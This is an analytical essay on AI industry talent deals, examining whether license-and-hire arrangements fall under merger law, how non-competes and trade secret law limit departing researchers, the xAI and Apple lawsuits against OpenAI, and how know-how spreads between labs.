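In *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship*, Kim (2022), again using Census data, found that acquisitions made acquired employees substantially more likely to become entrepreneurs. He suggests that they leave to pursue ideas the new owner may not prioritize. Buying a team may therefore make its members more likely to found a company that competes with the lab.

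### Who gains and who loses

Founders usually do best, because they receive both a share of the price and a new pay package. In Bar-Isaac and colleagues' model, a founder who owns part of the startup gets back some of what employees lose in the purchase. But founders give up control, which matters to people who left a large company to get it.

Investors gain if the startup was struggling and may lose if it was doing well. In both models the buyer can often pay only what the startup would have earned alone, so investors who expected much more are disappointed. According to The Information, a lawyer for the investment firm Thomvest responded by adding "an exclusive and material license" of a startup's intellectual property to the list of events that count as a sale and trigger payments to investors. The clause may not help much, because the licenses in these deals are usually non-exclusive,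 and a buyer that mainly wants the people loses little by giving up exclusivity.

The staff who remain face the greatest risk, as Windsurf's employees found before Cognition bought the company, but there may be very few of them. *Reverse Acquihires in AI* (Haekens, 2026) reports that only two employees stayed at Inflection.

Customers may lose a product and gain a better one elsewhere. Fridman (2026) argues that Microsoft took over Inflection's original mission while Inflection's new leaders changed direction, so the deal affected competition in nearly the same way as an ordinary acquisition. People who wanted a friendly chatbot could still get one, but they had one fewer independent company to choose from. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few users, so the loss was probably small at the time. It is impossible to measure what customers might have lost later, had Inflection recovered.

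Rivals lose the chance to hire the team and face a stronger competitor, at least while the team stays. Since researchers can leave, buying a team to keep it from a rival only delays the rival's chance to hire them. If they stay for 1.75 years, as in Ng and Stuart's data, that delay may be long enough to matter. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so a rival that waits nearly two years for a team could miss several generations of models.

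## Whether merger law reaches these deals

Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia appear to have made their license-and-hire deals without first notifying US merger authorities. Whether they had to depends mostly on an unsettled question of whether taking on another company's team and know-how legally counts as an acquisition, as buying a factory or a patent can.

The rules come from the Clayton Act of 1914, which restricted buying a competitor's shares but not its assets. Congress closed that gap in 1950, and in 1976 the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act required companies to report large deals in advance, because a merger is much easier to stop than to undo. *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (Fridman 2026, University of Chicago Law Review) argues from this history that merger law should now cover license-and-hire deals. But Congress changed the law in 1950 and 1976, whereas Fridman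 wants regulators to read the existing law more broadly.

### When a company must file

An HSR filing goes to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which both enforce competition law. The companies must then wait, usually for up to 30 days, before they complete the deal. To require a filing, the voting shares or assets being bought must meet a minimum value, which has been $133.9 million since 17 February 2026, according to Consilium Law. For mid-sized deals, the requirement also depends on the two companies' sales and assets.

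Most of the license-and-hire deals met the minimum size for a US merger filing. Even Amazon's payment to Covariant, which Fridman puts at $380 million, was nearly three times the 2026 minimum. The deals fall outside the filing rules because of what the buyer gets. *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, explains that the FTC office in charge of filings has long held that a non-exclusive license is not an asset, whatever it costs. Hiring people, even a whole leadership team, doesn't require a filing either. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, but press reports at the time described the shares as non-voting, which would also exempt the purchase.

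An exclusive license is different, because granting one is close to selling the technology. Under guidance from 2017, the agencies can also treat a license as exclusive if it is exclusive in practice. That would be hard to show for most of these deals, since startups such as Inflection and Windsurf could still sell their technology afterwards. Fridman doesn't want regulators to rely on the license anyway, because a buyer could assign more of the payment to other parts of the deal. Microsoft, for example, could have paid Inflection less for the license and more for the promise not to sue.

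### Deals designed to avoid a filing

Under HSR Rule 801.90, if companies arrange a transaction to avoid a filing, regulators disregard the arrangement and apply the law to the substance of the transaction. They have rarely used the rule, and mostly against schemes that hid an ordinary purchase.

In 1988 several investors, including Donald Trump, settled claims that an investment bank had bought shares on their behalf. The bank held the shares for a while, which kept each investor below the reporting threshold, and either side could later insist that the investor take them over. Trump agreed to pay $750,000.

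The best-known recent case involved Canon and Toshiba. In March 2016 Toshiba needed to sell its medical-equipment business before its financial year ended, which left no time for a merger review. Canon paid about $6.1 billion for one non-voting share and options to take control, while a specially created company held the voting shares. Canon then filed for review and exercised its options in December, after the authorities cleared the deal. Canon and Toshiba later paid $2.5 million each to settle.

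After that case, FTC staff suggested a simple test, which HSF Kramer quotes, of whether the benefit that motivated the structure comes from avoiding or delaying a filing. License-and-hire deals could fall on either side. Hutchinson thinks speed is a large part of their appeal, and notes that major merger investigations now take nearly a year on average. Time saved by skipping the review is the sort of benefit the staff had in mind. But Microsoft told the UK authority that it had its own chatbot and no use for Inflection's, a reason unrelated to filing. A company's internal documents would be the best guide to which motive mattered more.

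HSF Kramer argues that license-and-hire deals differ from the earlier cases because nobody holds shares on the buyer's behalf and the deal doesn't turn into a purchase once regulators clear it. The firm adds that companies are allowed to price a deal just below the filing threshold, even if their only reason is to avoid filing.

Even if regulators ignore the form of Nvidia's deal with Groq and look only at its substance, they still have to show that Nvidia acquired an asset, because hiring alone doesn't require a merger filing.

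### Whether a team is an asset

Section 7 of the Clayton Act applies to deals of any size, whether or not a filing was due. It bars a company from acquiring "any part of the assets" of another if the effect may be to substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly, as Torys (2026), another law firm, explains. The meaning of "assets" affects both whether a company had to report its deal and whether the deal was legal. The answers to these two questions could differ because the FTC's position on non-exclusive licenses concerns only the filing rules.

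David Wong argues in the Yale Law Journal that human capital can be an asset under Section 7. He warns that large companies could otherwise keep gathering critical skills through these deals without a formal acquisition, according to The National Law Review's *How AI talent deals are testing Clayton Act Section 7*. His warning is a reason to define assets broadly, but it doesn't show that the law already does.

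Regulators sometimes allow a merger only if the companies sell part of the business to someone else, and the settlement lists what the buyer must receive. Several of these lists include know-how, and one defines business information to include the "unwritten knowledge of employees". Fridman reasons that if a company can sell such knowledge, another company can acquire it. Fridman also cites a 1960 court decision in which the judge called "acquire" and "assets" generic, imprecise words with no technical meaning. In 1990, FTC staff agreed that a purchase of only intangible assets, including know-how, trade secrets and goodwill, came under the filing rules.

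These precedents are less similar to the AI deals than they look. In each settlement, a company agreed to sell its know-how as part of a business. Inflection didn't sell what its employees knew and could not have made them stay. Fridman acknowledges that no such settlement has listed employees themselves as assets.

A team can arguably count as an asset even though nobody owns its members or can sell them. The most natural objection is that workers are free to resign, but customers are free to leave too, and the Justice Department's guidance on merger settlements treats an established customer base as something one company can transfer to another. Buying an advertising agency is clearly an acquisition, even though the buyer gets little besides staff and clients, all of whom could leave the next day. Another part of the Clayton Act does say that "the labor of a human being is not a commodity",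 but Congress wrote those words to protect unions.

Fridman also thinks the payments are too large for ordinary licenses. Up to 2018, the highest upfront fee for a biopharmaceutical license was $240 million, well under half of what Microsoft paid Inflection. The comparison is rough because a drug license often brings later payments as well. The $30 million Microsoft paid for a promise not to sue is more informative, because it suggests that the employees' freedom to resign does not fully explain the deal.

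The case for calling a deal an acquisition is fairly strong when the buyer hires nearly everyone, pays the startup and continues its work. It is much weaker when only a few people move and the startup carries on as before.

### Whether reviewing these deals would trap workers

John Rizzo, an Nvidia spokesman, defended the Groq deal partly by saying that the law protects workers' right "to pursue their dreams". A merger review could make it harder for workers to change jobs. If Inflection's 70 employees had been forced to wait a year to start at Microsoft, some might have lost their offers, and Inflection would have spent the year with leaders who had already decided to leave.

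Fridman replies that a resignation alone should never trigger a review. Regulators would look for a large payment to the startup, and also consider what share of its staff had moved and whether the buyer had taken over its work.

That protects ordinary job changes, but the people in these deals could still face a delay. A rule that applies only when the buyer pays the startup also gives buyers a reason to hire the team and pay the startup nothing, which would be worse for investors and the employees left behind. The risk of a lawsuit from the startup would discourage some buyers, but probably not all.

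Undoing a completed deal would also be difficult, because a court is unlikely to order researchers back to their old employer. But it could make it easier for them to leave their new one. When Disney had to sell part of a business in 2019, the court order barred it from interfering if the buyer tried to hire certain employees. A similar order against Nvidia or Google would give researchers more choice, but a startup that had lost its product and funding would struggle to win them back.

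### Whether there is a gap to close

Some critics deny that license-and-hire deals escape the law, and the International Center for Law and Economics' *Acquihires and Antitrust* calls the concern misplaced. The agencies can investigate unreported deals, and HSF Kramer notes that they often challenge deals below the filing threshold. The Sherman Act also bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, whether or not they involve an acquisition.

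However, Section 7 requires an acquisition, so it can't show that the law has no gap unless a team or a non-exclusive license counts as an asset. Timing also matters. The HSR Act gives regulators a chance to act before a merger takes effect, but Groq's engineers had been working at Nvidia for months while the Justice Department investigated.

*Control Capture and Competition* (2026), an essay in the Washington University Law Review, proposes closing the gap differently, by applying merger review when one firm gains control of another in practice and competition suffers, even if it buys no shares. This test might fit Meta's deal with Scale AI, in which Meta became a large shareholder. It fits the Groq deal less well, because Nvidia doesn't need to control a company whose engineers it has already hired.

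Even if a team is an asset, the government has to show that the deal is likely to harm competition. Courts applying Section 7 look ahead, so a startup can matter for what it might become, according to an article from NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general. But that is hard to predict. In Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets*, a former FTC official, Quillian, expects Section 7 to be hard to apply to these deals. He thinks the agencies' best arguments would be that a deal removes a possible future competitor, limits rivals' access to something they need, or entrenches a dominant firm.

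Those arguments fit Nvidia's deal with Groq better than Microsoft's deal with Inflection. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, and Groq designs chips for running finished models, a growing part of that market. Inflection had few users, and Microsoft's chatbot had several larger competitors.

### What the authorities have done

No authority is publicly known to have blocked or undone a license-and-hire deal. The table gives the latest public state of each inquiry.

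| Deal | Authority | Latest public state |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | UK Competition and Markets Authority | Found a reviewable merger and cleared it, 2024 |
| Microsoft and Inflection | European Commission | Closed without a decision, September 2024 |
| Microsoft and Inflection | German competition authority | Found a merger it had no power to review, November 2024 |
| Microsoft and Inflection | FTC | Opened in 2024; no findings published by May 2026 |
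| Amazon and Adept | FTC | Informal inquiry opened in 2024; apparently stalled |
| Google and Character.AI | US Justice Department | Reported in May 2025; still open in February 2026 |
| Nvidia and Groq | US Justice Department | Still open in September 2026 |

Only the UK authority made a full decision. Companies in the UK don't have to report mergers in advance, so the authority didn't need to ask whether Microsoft had avoided a filing. It considered the hiring, the license and the other agreements together and concluded that Microsoft had acquired at least part of Inflection. It also said that hiring employees alone can be enough for such a finding if they and their know-how allow a business activity to continue, which goes further than Fridman's proposal. It then cleared the deal because it did not expect a substantial loss of competition.

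The German authority agreed that taking over all the staff, along with the financing and intellectual property agreements, amounted to a merger. But it could not review the deal because Inflection had no substantial operations in Germany.

The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger. It concluded that Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots, and it saw Inflection's move into a different business as support for that conclusion. Inflection was too small to meet the EU's thresholds, so seven member states had asked the Commission to take the case. They withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled in September 2024 that countries could not refer mergers they had no power to review themselves. The Commission therefore never issued a formal decision on whether the deal was a merger.

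The Commission has been revising its merger guidelines since 2025, but these explain how it judges the effects of mergers it already has the power to review. EU legislation sets the size thresholds for that power, so a deal for another small startup could still fall below them. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest online platforms to tell the Commission about planned mergers with other digital companies, even small ones, but it doesn't give the Commission the power to block them.

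The US FTC opened its inquiries into the Inflection and Adept deals under President Biden. Hutchinson says both appear to have stalled after the change of administration, but cites a news story from August 2024, before the change. Mondaq's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* reports that on 16 January 2026 Andrew Ferguson, President Trump's FTC chair, said the agency was starting to look "very closely" at these deals and might issue guidance. According to Consilium Law, he also said that such workarounds "aren't necessary anymore", apparently because the FTC would treat ordinary mergers fairly.

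In a letter to both agencies on 4 February, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal called the Scale AI, Windsurf and Groq deals "de facto mergers" and asked the agencies to block or reverse any that broke the law (U.S. Senate, 2026). The senators also said the Justice Department was investigating whether Google's deal with Character.AI had violated antitrust law and whether the companies had designed it to avoid scrutiny.

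Officials took a firmer line in March. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, called the deals a "red flag" when they seem designed to avoid review. A senior FTC staff member argued that the deals clearly involve acquiring assets (Koenig (2026), *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*). A week later, the FTC's top antitrust official said the structure appeared to have no purpose other than avoiding a filing (Koenig (2026), *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*).

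These remarks are hard to reconcile with the FTC's long-standing position that neither a non-exclusive license nor hiring requires a filing. HSF Kramer still described that as the rule in May. A company that relied on it would have a reasonable defence, so the FTC would have a stronger case if it first changed the rule for future deals.

Such a change has a precedent in the FTC's special rule for pharmaceutical patent licenses, which a federal appeals court upheld in 2015. The court followed a doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so a new rule for AI companies would be easier to challenge.

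The Groq inquiry is the most likely to show how far the existing rules extend. The Justice Department opened it shortly after the deal in December 2025 and sent Nvidia a formal demand for information, according to The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq*. The department is examining whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid antitrust review, as Stanciuc (2026) also reports in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*.

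Two people with knowledge of the inquiry told reporters that the department might fine Nvidia but probably wouldn't require it to undo the deal, and might find no wrongdoing. The maximum HSR fine in 2025 was $53,088 per day of violation. For a year-long violation, the maximum would be about $19.4 million, or roughly 0.1% of the $17 billion that Nvidia reportedly paid for Groq's license.

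## What a departing employee may lawfully take along

A researcher who resigns to join another lab needs no regulator's approval. A former employer that objects can rely on the researcher's contract or on trade secret law. Contracts do little to stop such moves in California, so the best-known lawsuits there over AI companies' hiring have been about trade secrets.

### Where non-competes still bind

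Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids non-competes, with narrow exceptions, including one that lets a founder who sells a company promise not to compete with the buyer. Two more laws took effect in January 2024. According to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*, they let employees sue over a void non-compete, even one they signed in another state, and require employers to tell staff that such clauses are void.

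An employer without a non-compete might try to get the same protection by arguing inevitable disclosure, meaning that the new job is so similar to the old one that the employee can't help using the old employer's secrets. Courts in some other states accept this argument. In 1995 a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order that kept a former PepsiCo manager out of his new job at Quaker, a competing drinks maker, for several months.

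California's courts reject this argument, known as inevitable disclosure. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* traces the rule to a 2002 case in which the lock maker Schlage tried to stop a former employee from working for a competitor. The court reasoned that accepting the argument would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a non-compete. So a researcher who ran reinforcement learning at one Californian lab can start the same job at another the next day, even if they might be tempted to reuse the old lab's methods. The main federal statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, also protects employees fairly well. A judge can put conditions on someone's new job only if there is evidence that they threaten to misuse secrets, not merely because of what they know.

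Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where courts can enforce non-competes. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some DeepMind staff there had six-month non-competes and some senior researchers had year-long ones, and that some people were paid not to work during that time, an arrangement called garden leave. Nando de Freitas, who had left DeepMind and later joined Microsoft, wrote publicly that DeepMind staff kept asking him how to escape these terms. Google replied that it used non-competes selectively. Business Insider relied on former employees, so its report doesn't show how common the year-long restrictions are.

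Unlike garden leave, a non-compete begins only when employment ends, and a British employer usually doesn't have to pay for it. English judges enforce a non-compete only if it protects a legitimate interest, such as confidential information, and goes no further than reasonably necessary. An employer that sets too long a period may therefore end up with no protection.

Models go out of date within months, so much of what a researcher knows about unreleased ones will be outdated after a year away. That makes a year-long restriction effective, but the researcher can also argue that its last few months protect nothing. I don't know of a British judgment that has tested this argument for an AI lab.

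As written, California's ban on noncompete agreements covers contracts signed elsewhere. But an English court would probably apply English law to a London researcher's contract, even if the new employer were in San Francisco. A DeepMind researcher in London may therefore have to wait before joining a competitor, while a Google colleague doing similar work in California would not.

Reform has been slow in both countries. In 2023 the British government proposed limiting non-competes to three months, but Parliament never passed the limit. The next government published a working paper in November 2025 with options ranging from a cap to an outright ban. The law had not changed when the consultation closed in February 2026. The 2023 proposal would have left garden leave alone, so a similar cap might lead rich employers to use longer notice periods instead. Paying a researcher to stay at home for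 a year costs Google little compared with what labs pay to hire one.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule in 2024 that would have banned nearly all non-competes. A federal judge in Texas struck it down before it took effect, and in September 2025 the FTC dropped its appeal and said it would pursue individual employers instead. Most of the rules therefore still come from state law and vary widely. In 2025 Florida passed a law that supports non-competes of up to four years for some highly paid employees.

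### What trade secret law forbids

To win under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company must prove that it had a trade secret, that the defendant misappropriated it, and that this caused or threatened harm. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, information that others could easily find out by proper means is not a trade secret. Misappropriation means acquiring the secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it without permission.

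The statute's list of improper means includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation and persuading someone else to break a duty of secrecy. Under the last of these, a company can become liable for what a recruit took before starting work. If a lab's recruiter tells a candidate to bring a rival's training code, the lab breaks the law once it gets the code, even if nobody there ever runs it. It is lawful to work out a secret independently or to take apart a product that the company bought honestly.

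Departing workers keep their general skills and experience. In 2020 a California appeals court ruled for Apple in a suit by Hooked Media, a startup that had discussed a sale to Apple and then lost staff to it. The court held that hiring people who know a competitor's business is not misappropriation unless the new employer also does something wrong. It reasoned that a lawsuit over a worker's own knowledge would in effect impose a non-compete after the fact.

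This distinction is hard to apply to AI research. An engineer who has dealt with many sudden jumps in a model's loss can surely use that judgement at the next lab, but can't email home the settings of a training run. Retyping the settings from memory may still be unlawful, because American courts have sometimes protected information that an employee memorised. A trade secret can also consist of the knowledge that an approach doesn't work, if finding that out was expensive. A researcher who tells new colleagues that an approach fails at scale could be drawing on general experience or revealing the result of an expensive experiment, depending on how specific the advice is.

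Companies have been suing more often. Mondaq cites a count of 1,552 new federal trade secret cases in 2025, about 20% more than the year before and the most since the Act took effect. The busiest federal court for these cases, which covers Los Angeles, received only 100 of them, or about 6%, so California's ban on non-competes probably doesn't explain most of the growth, even though it leaves employers there with few other ways to object to a departure.

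### xAI v. OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI, nearly all for OpenAI. In August, xAI sued one of the engineers, Xuechen Li, claiming that he had admitted stealing secrets about its chatbot, Grok, to take to OpenAI. Li has denied wrongdoing. A court temporarily barred him from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. OpenAI withdrew its job offer, and Li never worked there.

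xAI then sued OpenAI itself on 24 September, a date that Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), OpenAI's law firm, gives in its notice of the case. xAI's theory was that OpenAI had organised the departures to get hold of its secrets. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) goes through the allegations person by person. One engineer had allegedly uploaded all of xAI's source code to a personal cloud account. Another had allegedly copied files that included a recording of Musk discussing the company's plans. Two people had kept work chats on their own devices, and one tried to open an xAI document after starting at OpenAI but failed. Two others left for OpenAI without taking anything, as far as xAI claimed.

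OpenAI asked Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law. On 24 February 2026 Lin ruled that they would not. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had left at around the same time. Two of them had exchanged encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter. Lin found this too little to suggest that OpenAI had encouraged a theft.

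Employers can also be liable for what their staff do as part of their jobs. xAI's argument against OpenAI on this ground failed partly because Li had never joined OpenAI, so he couldn't have used anything there. xAI had good reason to seek the order against Li, but winning it weakened the case against OpenAI.

Lin gave xAI three weeks to improve its complaint. xAI asked for a six-month pause to look for more evidence, and she refused, saying it should have investigated before it sued (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026)).

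The second complaint, in March, rested on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that he had disclosed how it used reinforcement learning and other late-stage training to build Grok 4. The Next Web's *Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026) reports that xAI also alleged a motive, claiming that OpenAI was "lagging" in the techniques Li understood.

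OpenAI could be liable only if its engineers knew, or had reason to know, that they were hearing xAI's trade secrets. xAI relied on the claim that Li had shown or read out a slide marked "confidential". But the word could have referred to Li's promise to OpenAI to keep the recruitment process private. Even engineers who connected it with xAI might have thought the material was sensitive but not a trade secret. xAI offered no facts to rule out these innocent explanations.

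Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June 2026. She called it routine to ask about a candidate's past projects and work out where the candidate would fit best. If such questions counted as encouraging theft, she wrote, employers could be liable "any time they inquire about a candidate’s past work" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026). She also held that even if Li had revealed secrets, OpenAI had only received them passively, and that a company acquires a secret in the legal sense only if it does something to get it.

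I think the ruling is sensible, but it leaves rivals some room to learn from each other's staff. A lab could interview dozens of a competitor's researchers, ask open questions and listen, and most of the legal risk would fall on the candidates. If its engineers knowingly used a secret they had heard, the lab would be liable. The competitor would probably never find out, though, because a training technique is hidden inside the model, whereas using a customer list or a manufacturing method leaves visible signs.

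Legal procedure makes this harder, because a company can normally demand its opponent's internal documents only once it has a plausible complaint, and the evidence that would make a complaint about training methods plausible is often in those documents. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that, because of the February dismissal, the court never considered how xAI could prove that OpenAI had used its secrets. The June ruling didn't address that question either.

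OpenAI then asked xAI to pay about $1.04 million of its legal fees, which required showing that xAI had made the claim in bad faith. A judge refused on 30 September. xAI's allegations had fallen short but weren't "objectively specious", according to Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reported in July that xAI had appealed against the dismissal. That article may be unreliable, because it describes the suit as being about data-centre secrets, which doesn't match the final complaint. If an appeal is under way, a higher court could still revive the case.

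### Apple v. OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI over consumer devices on 10 July 2026, less than four weeks after xAI's final defeat. OpenAI had bought io Products, a hardware startup co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion, and was preparing to sell a smart speaker. Apple also sued io Products and two of its own former employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. Tan had spent roughly 24 years at Apple and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer (Herrera, 2026, *Apple accuses OpenAI, and former design star Jony Ive’s io Products firm*). Liu was an electrical engineer who joined OpenAI in January.

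Apple alleges that Liu kept a company laptop, used a login bug to get into Apple's network, and downloaded dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. He also allegedly told a colleague still at Apple how to copy files without alerting the security team. Tan allegedly used Apple's internal codenames to question candidates about unreleased products, and asked them to bring "actual parts" and prototypes to their interviews. According to Apple, he and colleagues also gave recruits an internal document describing the checks Apple makes when someone resigns. Apple also claims that OpenAI got one of its suppliers to carry out a secret metal-finishing process by pretending to have Apple's permission.

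OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets and that Apple wants to stop people from leaving. In August it asked the court to dismiss the suit as speculation. It has since argued that people who changed jobs still had access to some files without knowing or wanting it, and that Apple relied on unauthorised monitoring of Liu's personal messages.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Files Counterclaims Against Apple In Hardware Secrets Case* (2026) reports that over 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. Hiring them was lawful. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor quoted in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), distinguishes the recruiting from the claim that employees took documents that OpenAI is using, which would be "a problem for OpenAI" if true. Apple has sued only two of these employees. Its investigation reportedly identified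 another eleven as possible witnesses or participants, so even by Apple's account, about 3% of the group is under suspicion.

Judge Edward Davila gave Apple early access to some of OpenAI's evidence on 13 October. OpenAI had to hand over copies of devices it had already collected for the case, the guides and scripts it used to interview Apple candidates, and the technical presentations those candidates gave. Davila also let Apple read messages between Liu and another former Apple employee, and question the two of them under oath, as well as Tan and company representatives. Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026) gives the deadlines as five days for material OpenAI had already gathered and 14 days for the rest.

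TuttoTech's *Apple-OpenAI, il giudice ordina di consegnare chat e prove sui segreti commerciali* (2026) reports that the judge refused Apple early access to OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries. He also postponed a broad request for anything containing "Apple Originated Information" because he found the phrase too vague. Apple could therefore examine the hiring process before the products. Experts for the two companies already disagree about whether Liu used a file containing Apple's secrets in March 2026. Apple's concluded that Liu did, and OpenAI's found no evidence of it.

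At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple and issue an injunction barring OpenAI from using the disputed information while the case continued. OpenAI then promised not to use it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* reports that the judge can enforce the promise, and that OpenAI must also copy the devices of 14 employees. Apple has since said that OpenAI was "ordered" to stop, but Bloomberg reports that OpenAI agreed voluntarily once an order looked likely. The promise gives Apple most of the protection it wanted without a finding that OpenAI did anything wrong.

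A judge considering an early injunction has to assess who is likely to win, so Davila's remark suggests that he took Apple's evidence seriously. But he had not yet heard trial witnesses and could change his mind. He later allowed Apple to seek more evidence, including evidence of which AI tools the people involved had used. The trial will begin on 19 July 2027, and the lawyers have to meet by 1 June to discuss a settlement, according to TuttoTech's *Apple contro OpenAI, il processo per i segreti commerciali inizierà a luglio* (2026).

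OpenAI has also accused Apple. On the day of the October hearing, it said that an employee who had come from Apple and later returned there had sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased OpenAI device to personal accounts. It alleged that the employee had also presented OpenAI's plans to senior Apple executives. Apple says it found no evidence to support the claims.

On 27 November OpenAI filed the accusation as counterclaims, the latest major step in the case. Larson reports in *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions* that OpenAI also challenges two terms in Apple's employment agreements. One bars former employees from recruiting Apple staff for a year. The other, OpenAI argues, defines confidential information to include nearly everything non-public that an employee learns at Apple. If OpenAI is right about the second term, a confidentiality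 agreement could restrict former employees in some of the same ways as a non-compete, even in a state that bans non-competes.

### What separates the two cases

Apple accuses OpenAI of the conduct that Lin could not find in xAI's complaint. Apple says Tan asked candidates for specific confidential objects, whereas xAI described an interview in which Li volunteered information. Apple also alleges that OpenAI's managers had its own "Need to Know" document, while xAI had to guess what OpenAI's engineers understood from one word on a slide. Apple further claims that OpenAI used its confidential information, through the metal-finishing supplier. Apple still has to prove all of this, and OpenAI can defend its hiring by citing the Hooked Media ruling, which Apple won.

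The kind of secret may also partly explain the difference. Apple had evidence before it sued because it could check its own network for signs of Liu's access and read messages left on its former employees' devices. Hardware also passes through suppliers, who may notice when a second customer asks for the same unusual process. xAI could see what its engineers had downloaded, but not how OpenAI trained its models. So even a lab whose training methods had been taken might be unable to write a complaint as strong as Apple's.

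The rule that helped OpenAI against xAI could weaken its counterclaim against Apple. If Apple's executives only listened while a returning employee described OpenAI's plans, Apple could argue that it received them passively. OpenAI would then need to show that Apple asked for the information or used it. Davila doesn't have to follow Lin's reasoning, since both are judges of the same court.

No court has found in either case that anyone stole a model's training methods. Lin dismissed xAI's claim without determining whether Li's presentation revealed any, and Apple's suit is about hardware. xAI's separate case against Li, still active in June 2026, is more relevant because it concerns what he allegedly took from the team that built Grok. Even if xAI won, the ruling would establish only what Li did, since he never started work at OpenAI.

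## How know-how spreads between labs and how labs try to contain it

Labs learn most of what they get from each other lawfully, often without anyone changing jobs. Researchers talk to friends at other labs, read each other's papers and try each other's products. Some companies publish their models for anyone to download. A lab can also train its own model on a rival model's answers, a technique called distillation, although the rival's terms of service usually forbid it.

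These channels spread different kinds of knowledge. A product shows that something is possible and worth copying. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Competitors still learned that letting a model work through a problem at length improved its results. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, with a paper on how it had trained the model, so American labs could learn from DeepSeek.

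A lab can copy some of a rival's results through distillation, which means sending the rival's model many questions and training its own model to give similar answers. Because the lab doesn't learn the rival's methods this way, it has to repeat the process when the rival improves. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Outsiders can't check that count, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused.

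Informal talk is the hardest channel to measure. In the 1980s the economist Eric von Hippel interviewed engineers at American steel minimills. At nearly every company, they said they routinely traded know-how with engineers at other firms, including direct competitors. They expected help in return and withheld what mattered most to their own firm. If AI researchers behave similarly, talk between friends spreads useful hints but few of a lab's most valuable secrets.

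### What a hire knows that a paper leaves out

Suppose a lab tests 20 changes to its training method in small experiments. Eight look promising, but only two still help in a large model, and the lab publishes a paper about those two. A competitor can copy both. If it wants more improvements, it will probably try some of the other six, because they look good in small experiments. If each large test costs $3 million, a new hire who remembers that all six failed could save the competitor up to $18 million and a lot of chip time.

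A hire can also answer questions, notice when colleagues are misapplying a method, and tell them which details in a paper don't matter. But a hire can also draw the wrong lesson from a past failure. A change may have failed because of a programming error or because the model was too small, and a confident recruit could talk a lab out of an idea that would now work.

### What engineers carried in other industries

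Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, used patent citations to trace know-how in the semiconductor industry. A patent cites the earlier inventions it builds on. Almeida and Kogut took a set of important patents, found the later patents that cited them, and compared each citing patent with a similar one of about the same date that didn't cite the original. If the citing patents came from the original inventor's region more often than the comparison patents did, know-how was staying local.

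Almeida and Kogut found that know-how stayed local in only some regions, most clearly in Silicon Valley. They also followed inventors' careers and found that patents cited other local patents more often where engineers moved more between local firms. This fits the idea that engineers carry know-how with them, though Silicon Valley differs from other regions in many ways besides how often engineers change jobs.

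In *Learning-by-Hiring*, Jaeyong Song, Almeida and Geraldine Wu (2003) studied engineers who moved from American companies to foreign ones. The hiring company learned more when it relied less on its own earlier inventions, when the engineer's expertise was far from what it already knew, and when the engineer worked outside its main technology. By that reasoning, a young lab should learn more from a hire than an established lab that hires someone for work it already does well.

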